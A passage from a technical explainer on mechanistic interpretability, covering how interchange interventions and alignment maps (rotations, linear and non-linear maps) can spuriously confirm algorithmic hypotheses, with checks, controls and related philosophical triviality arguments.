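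In Qwen, when restricted DAS could not use the single direction of greatest variation or the original DAS direction, 49 of its 154 successes on verb agreement were suspect. With the four directions of greatest variation excluded, 47 of 155 were suspect, or about 30%. All the suspect successes occurred at the final token. In Pythia-6.9B, restricted DAS with one such direction excluded had no suspect successes among 2,232 across three tasks.

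The Qwen cases are only possible errors, because restricted DAS succeeded on only about 6% of the pairs, and clamping can exaggerate a dependence if later layers react to the clamping. The low figures for standard interventions may also be too low. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of false successes that used visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that stayed within normal ranges. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention heads. The results are good evidence that standard swaps on these tasks seldom depend on individual neurons with abnormal values, but they don't rule out subtler routes.

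### Checks to run

No single check covers every case, but several are cheap once an alignment exists.

| Check | Warning sign | What it can miss or misjudge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Include pairs in which the variable has the same value | the output differs from the hypothesis | hypotheses that also fit ordinary behaviour, such as the carry |
| Swap the whole component too | the learned direction works but the whole component has no effect | locations that hold several variables, where a full swap changes too much |
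| Drop the part of the direction that later layers ignore | most of the effect disappears | parasites built from directions that the model uses |
| Train the same kind of map for an absurd effect | it scores about as well as the real hypothesis | whether the variable exists in another form |
| Remove the learned directions from ordinary runs | accuracy on the task hardly changes | real contributions that backup components replace |
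| Clamp later neurons to their normal ranges | the swap stops working | unusual combinations of normal values |
| Repeat the swaps in new contexts | the effect changes or disappears | contexts that nobody thought to test |

Researchers should prioritize the absurd-effect check whenever they move to a more flexible map because a rotation has failed. The check requires another training run, which took Sutter and colleagues about 95 minutes per layer for the addition task on one A40 graphics processor. Researchers should use the same map, layer and amount of training data for both effects, since an absurd hypothesis that fails with less training is not a fair control.

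It also helps to run each check on a variable that the model almost certainly uses, such as grammatical number in verb agreement. If the check flags that variable too, then flagging the new alignment is little evidence against it. Planted pathways test whether the check misses real problems, since a check that fails to find a known false route can't rule out an unknown one.

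## Deciding how much freedom the alignment map may have

An alignment map re-expresses a hidden state in new coordinates before a swap and converts the result back afterwards. The kind of map that a researcher permits can decide whether a network passes the test. The one-step adding network, for example, has three hidden neurons with the values x + y, x + y + z and z, and its output is just the second value. Swapping the first neuron has no effect, so the network fails the test for adding x and y first. But it passes if the map may subtract the first neuron's value from the second's:

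| Step | Base (1, 2, 3) | Source (4, 5, 6) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden state | (3, 6, 3) | (9, 15, 6) |
| Subtract the first number from the second | (3, 3, 3) | (9, 6, 6) |
| Copy the first number from source to base | (9, 3, 3) | |
| Add the first number back to the second | (9, 12, 3) | |

The output is now 12, the counterfactual label. The same map works for every pair of inputs, and swapping the second coordinate moves z correctly too. A check for unusual hidden states would not flag this swap, because the network computes the same state, (9, 12, 3), on the input (4, 5, 3).

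Subtracting one neuron from another is a linear operation, but no rotation gives the right output for every pair here. Whether we conclude that this network implements the algorithm therefore depends on which maps we allow, and each choice rests on an assumption about how networks encode variables.

| Permitted map | Assumed encoding of a variable | Does the one-step network pass? |
| --- | --- | --- |
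| None | its own group of neurons | no |
| Rotation | its own directions, perpendicular to those of other variables | no |
| Invertible linear map | straight directions at any angle, possibly stretched | yes |
| Non-linear invertible map | any form | yes |

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* calls the assumption in the first row the privileged bases hypothesis. Rotations and other linear maps rest on the linear representation hypothesis, and the maps in the last row rest on the non-linear representation hypothesis. Each kind of map includes the kinds above it, so if the search always finds the best map, the score never falls as the map becomes freer.

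Researchers can also limit how much a linear map stretches the state. In their definition of a representation, Sun and Toneva allow only linear maps that never lengthen a vector. If an alignment map and its inverse both had to meet this condition, only rotations and reflections would be left.

### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

Denis Sutter and three co-authors prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any invertible function, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. The theorem needs five assumptions:

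1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends. This holds for text and digital images.
2. Different inputs always produce different hidden states, at every layer. Sutter's team prove that this is almost certain for an untrained transformer, the type of network behind most language models, if its numbers have unlimited precision.
3. At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output. Language models can break this rule in theory but seem to obey it in practice.
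4. The network is big enough to give each variable in the algorithm a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the correct answer on every input.

A small example shows how the proof works. A network receives two bits, copies them into two hidden neurons, and outputs true if the neurons sum to more than 1.5, which happens only when both bits are 1. The hypothesis is that it first computes V, which is 1 if the bits differ, and then outputs true if V is 0 and the first bit is 1. This algorithm is right on all four inputs, but nothing in the network computes V. The following map makes every swap of V succeed anyway:

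1. Give each ordinary hidden state a code made of two equal numbers. The state (0, 0) becomes (1, 1), (0, 1) becomes (2, 2), (1, 0) becomes (3, 3) and (1, 1) becomes (4, 4). Either number alone now identifies the input.
2. Align V with the first number. V is 0 when that number is 1 or 4, and 1 when it is 2 or 3.
3. Swap the first number from the source (0, 0) into the base (1, 0). The result is the code (1, 3), which no input has, so the map may convert it into any hidden state that is still unused.
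4. Look up the counterfactual label. V is now 0 and the base's first bit is 1, so the label is true. Convert (1, 3) into an unused state whose sum is above 1.5, such as (2, 5).

Swaps can produce 12 mixed codes, of which 3 require the output to be true and 9 require it to be false. The network has infinitely many unused hidden states that produce each output, so the map can match every mixed code to a state that gives the required one. The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. It works because the inputs are countable while the real numbers are uncountable, which leaves plenty of unused codes and hidden states.

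In this construction, the map contains the right answer for every mixed code, and the network only has to turn a suitable state into that answer. The swaps succeed, but they provide no evidence that the network computes V.

The second assumption matters because a map cannot restore information that the network has discarded. The one-step adding network computes the same hidden state for (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3), so no map can align it with an algorithm that adds y and z first. That sum is 5 on the first input and 4 on the second, but swapping in the hidden state from either input would have the same effect. If even a very flexible map fails, the information may be missing, or the search may have been too weak to find it.

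### Learning such maps in practice

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone can find it, so Sutter's team tried to learn such maps by gradient descent. They used a reversible network as the alignment map. Each layer splits the hidden state into two halves and adds a learned function of one half to the other. Subtracting the same function undoes the step, so the map is invertible however complicated the function is.

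They started with hierarchical equality, in a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons. With rotations, they found the same drop in scores from the first layer to the third that Geiger and colleagues had found with DAS. With a ten-layer reversible map, the scores for the two equalities were close to perfect in every layer. This removed the drop, which had been the main evidence about where the network combines the two equalities.

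They then applied the method to this network at different stages of training. In the first layer of an untrained network, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% for the model with both equalities, where guessing gives 50%. Simpler maps scored lower at first and improved with training.

The other experiments used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the repeated-name task. The high-level model has one variable, which records the order of the names. In "Ann and Bob found a mango. Bob gave it to", the order is ABBA, so the answer is the first name, Ann. If the last sentence began with Ann, the order would be ABAB and the answer would be Bob. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. But with a non-linear map at the middle layer, IIA reached 100% in untrained models of every size.

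Sutter's team compared maps of different complexity throughout the largest model's training. The model began to get the task right at about step 3,000.

| Map | IIA early in training | IIA in the fully trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation | roughly follows the model's accuracy | close to perfect |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | below perfect | perfect |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | near perfect, with a dip at step 1,000 | near perfect |
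| Non-linear, 8 layers | near perfect, even before training | near perfect |

The untrained models break the theorem's fifth assumption because they can't do the task. They can still score 100% because the assumption matters only when the swap changes nothing. If the base and source are the same, the map and its inverse cancel, and the model gives its usual wrong answer. When they differ, the map can convert the mixed state into one that gives the right answer.

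An IIA well above the network's own accuracy may mean that the map has learned the task. Rotations sometimes produced such scores too. But a swap can also raise the score by replacing a faulty state with a good one, as probably happened with Alpaca.

Sutter's team call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who permit only linear maps may miss variables that the network encodes in other ways, but if they permit any map, they can confirm almost any hypothesis. There is no principled way to choose a limit between these extremes.

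### Does the map work on new inputs?

The proof uses complete knowledge of the network and of every possible input, which Sutter's team describe as an extreme form of overfitting. It doesn't guarantee that gradient descent can find the map from limited data, or that a learned map will work on new inputs.

Two results from Sutter's team show that this matters. When they trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA on the new names was low. And in hierarchical equality, no map got much above 50% IIA for the model that copies the first object, even though further experiments suggested that the hidden states identify that object. The team attribute this to the limited capacity of their reversible network, since a perfect map can be hard to learn even when one exists.

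Maps are usually tested on held-out pairs, but a good score on new pairs of a familiar kind can't show that the network, rather than the map, performs the computation. The maps for untrained Pythia models also did well on held-out sentences, as long as the names had appeared in the maps' training data. Sutter's team say it would be interesting to find out why.

### Rocks, walls and neural networks

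Philosophers faced a version of this problem decades earlier. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that an ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that steps through a fixed set of states. A rock passes through a series of different physical states, so someone can label the first as the machine's first state, and so on. John Searle made a similar point in 1992 when he said that the wall behind him was running a word processor. These triviality arguments suggest that claiming an object runs a particular program is empty if people can choose the labels freely.

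David Chalmers replied that the labels must also be right about what would have happened in other circumstances. He added that each component of a program's state must correspond to a separate part of the object. Putnam's labels for the rock fail these conditions because they cover only the states that actually occurred.

Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the new theorem as an even stronger triviality argument, because a network meets such causal conditions if the map is free enough. They consider excluding strange maps by allowing only "natural" ones or by requiring an independent account of what the network's states represent, but point out that neither restriction follows from the view of causal explanation that motivates interchange interventions. On that view, an explanation should let people control a system and predict what would happen if something were different, and even a contrived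 map does both. They therefore accept the triviality and keep their permissive definition of implementation.

On one common view, a state represents "these two shapes are the same" partly because of its causal role, which is what produces it and what it affects. If a network implements every algorithm for its task, its states play every such role and so represent far too much. Geiger, Harding and Icard think it makes sense to speak of representation only when the supposed representation is central to how the system generalises.

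They also judge an explanation by how well it generalises, because people observe only a sample of what a system does, want to know how it will change with further training, and rarely have a complete list of a task's cases. Suppose a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can tell whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. If she does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, she should also manage when arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. A map like the one in the proof gives no basis for predicting this, because its list of codes has no entry for arrows.

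Their answer seems right. Counterfactual simulation predicted correct answers on unfamiliar inputs using only linear maps, which shows that a located variable can be useful in this way. But their answer gives researchers no rule for choosing a map in advance. They can only compare maps on the new inputs they have thought of, and a map that does well on those may fail on others.

### Are variables encoded linearly?

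Many researchers avoid the dilemma by using only linear maps. How well this works depends on whether networks really encode variables along straight directions.

There is a lot of evidence that neural networks often encode values linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard list studies that found linear encodings for arithmetic, sentiment, facts, the truth of statements, grammar and the state of a game. A plausible reason is that a later layer can easily read a value that lies along a direction. However, most of these studies looked only for linear encodings, so they can show that such encodings are common but not that other kinds are rare.

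Comparing different kinds of map avoids some of this circularity. In the largest Pythia model, the score for rotations rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while the score for the most flexible map stayed near 100% throughout. This suggests that the rotation score reflected something the model had learned. Sutter's team share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally.

The clearest counterexample comes from small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences of symbols. Each symbol has its own direction, and its position in the sequence determines how far the state extends along that direction. In a simplified version with lengths of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 for the three positions, the network would store A, B, A as 1.01 times A's direction plus 0.1 times B's. The 1.01 combines the first and third symbols, so no set of directions contains the first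 symbol alone. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation.

Other exceptions are less serious. Language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, a curve like a coiled spring. *Arithmetic in the Wild* explains that a value on a circle corresponds to an angle instead of a position along a line. But a circle lies in a plane, so DAS can transfer the day by swapping both of that plane's coordinates together. The result is still a point on the circle, because both coordinates come from the same input.

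The shape matters more for steering, which can move a state part of the way towards another. In an experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues, summarised in the slides *CD3 Hack Friday 05 15 26* (2026), moving the state along the curve shifted the model's answers steadily through neighbouring values. Moving it in a straight line, which cuts across the inside of the curve, made the answers jump between values that are not neighbours.

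An encoding can also look non-linear because the researcher has chosen the wrong variable. A model trained on the board game Othello seemed to encode the board non-linearly when researchers looked for black and white pieces. Later work found a linear encoding of whether each piece belonged to the player whose turn it was. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model. Linear maps are therefore a reasonable starting point, though this evidence is weaker if few people have looked for non-linear encodings.

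*Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (2026) recommends measuring whether a given representation has a linear description instead of assuming it does. It studies image transformations and proves that a natural class of descriptions that treat each dimension separately can't reproduce a transformation that eventually returns to its starting point.

Linearity is no guarantee of a genuine match either, as Sutter and colleagues showed with parasite features.

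### Which differences between maps are harmless

A flexible map would cause less trouble if researchers knew which choices in its design affect the conclusion. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that every interpretability claim should specify the quantity it estimates, the interventions it allows, and the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. They warn that without a precise target, structures no more meaningful than a random baseline may do well even on a well-designed score. By this standard, "100% IIA with an eight-layer non-linear map" is a weak claim, because nearly every algorithm for the task could produce the same result.

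The available data also limit what anyone can distinguish. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, where only a magnet reveals that one is magnetised. Likewise, if sentiment and topic always change together in the training examples, a method may find a direction that represents their combination but be unable to separate the two.

Some ambiguity is harmless, and *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) works out exactly how much. The paper assumes that a representation's coordinates fall into blocks, each standing for one concept, and that researchers intervene only on whole blocks. Some representation-learning methods provably recover the right blocks under certain assumptions, but leave the coordinates inside each block undetermined. Two models trained separately may therefore encode the same block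 with different numbers.

Zaghw and colleagues prove that a change of coordinates preserves every abstraction built on the blocks if and only if it applies an invertible function inside each block and then reorders the coordinates. The researcher must keep track of which coordinates belong to which concept after the reordering.

A change that mixes blocks can break the match. Suppose two bits, x₁ and x₂, each form their own block and stand for separate concepts. The new coordinates are y₁, which is 1 if the bits differ, and y₂ = x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 in the old coordinates means copying y₂ into y₁ in the new ones, so the intervention no longer sets a coordinate to a fixed value. Swaps go wrong too:

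| Step | Base | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old coordinates (x₁, x₂) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| New coordinates (y₁, y₂) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Copy y₁ from source to base | (1, 1) | |
| Convert back | (0, 1) | |

Moving x₁ from source to base should have given (1, 1), but the swap changed nothing.

If a map transforms each block separately, swapping a whole block and converting back has the same effect as swapping the original block, however complicated the transformation is. Any improvement in IIA from a non-linear map must therefore come from mixing coordinates across blocks. The map in the proof mixes them so thoroughly that every coordinate of its codes identifies the entire input.

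The theorem is about preserving every possible abstraction, so a map that mixes blocks may still preserve a particular one. Suppose one concept is whether x₁ and x₂ differ and another is whether x₃ and x₄ differ. Flipping both x₁ and x₂ whenever x₃ is 1 mixes the two blocks but changes neither concept.

In a small experiment with artificial data, Zaghw and colleagues transferred interventions between separately trained models, using a fitted map for each block, and the interventions had approximately the intended effects. But the method starts from blocks that already correspond to concepts, so it doesn't help a researcher find such blocks in a language model, and sparse autoencoders aren't guaranteed to produce them.

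### Controls for a flexible map

Researchers had a similar argument about probes years earlier, because a powerful probe can learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network encodes. They never agreed on a single solution, but their controls also work for alignment maps.

The most direct control is to repeat the search on a network with the same architecture but random weights, using the same kind of map and the same amount of data. A high score on this network shows that the map can produce the predicted outputs without any learned algorithm. Results with rotations need this control too, since even DAS can score above chance on random networks.

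A high score is better evidence when the trained network scores higher than its untrained version. But the two smallest Pythia models had lower IIA after training than before, perhaps because training had made their hidden states more alike and the information in them harder to extract. A random network can therefore be easier to align than a trained one, and a small difference between them doesn't prove that the trained network lacks the variable.

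The researcher can also use random labels to test the map on the trained network itself, as in the absurd-effect check. For probes, the researcher assigns each word an arbitrary label and checks whether the probe can learn the labels. For swaps, the researcher gives an intermediate variable arbitrary values and trains the map to make the network behave as if it used those values. The labels should belong to words or other reusable parts of the input, so that the researcher can test both hypotheses on new combinations of those parts.

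The score is also more informative if the researcher reports it for several maps, from single neurons to the most flexible one, on both the trained and the untrained network. For the largest Pythia model, such a report would show a big gap between the two networks with rotations and almost none with the eight-layer map. Minimum description length turns the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity into one number by counting the bits needed to communicate the correct labels using the probe. A complicated probe has to save enough bits to offset its own complexity.

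Even with these controls, researchers need to test the map on a different kind of input, such as new names, another currency or a reworded prompt. They must keep the map frozen during this test, because retraining it would give it another chance to learn the task. The non-linear map failed this test in the Pythia experiment. Researchers should also choose the new inputs before comparing maps. Otherwise they can keep trying maps until one happens to pass.
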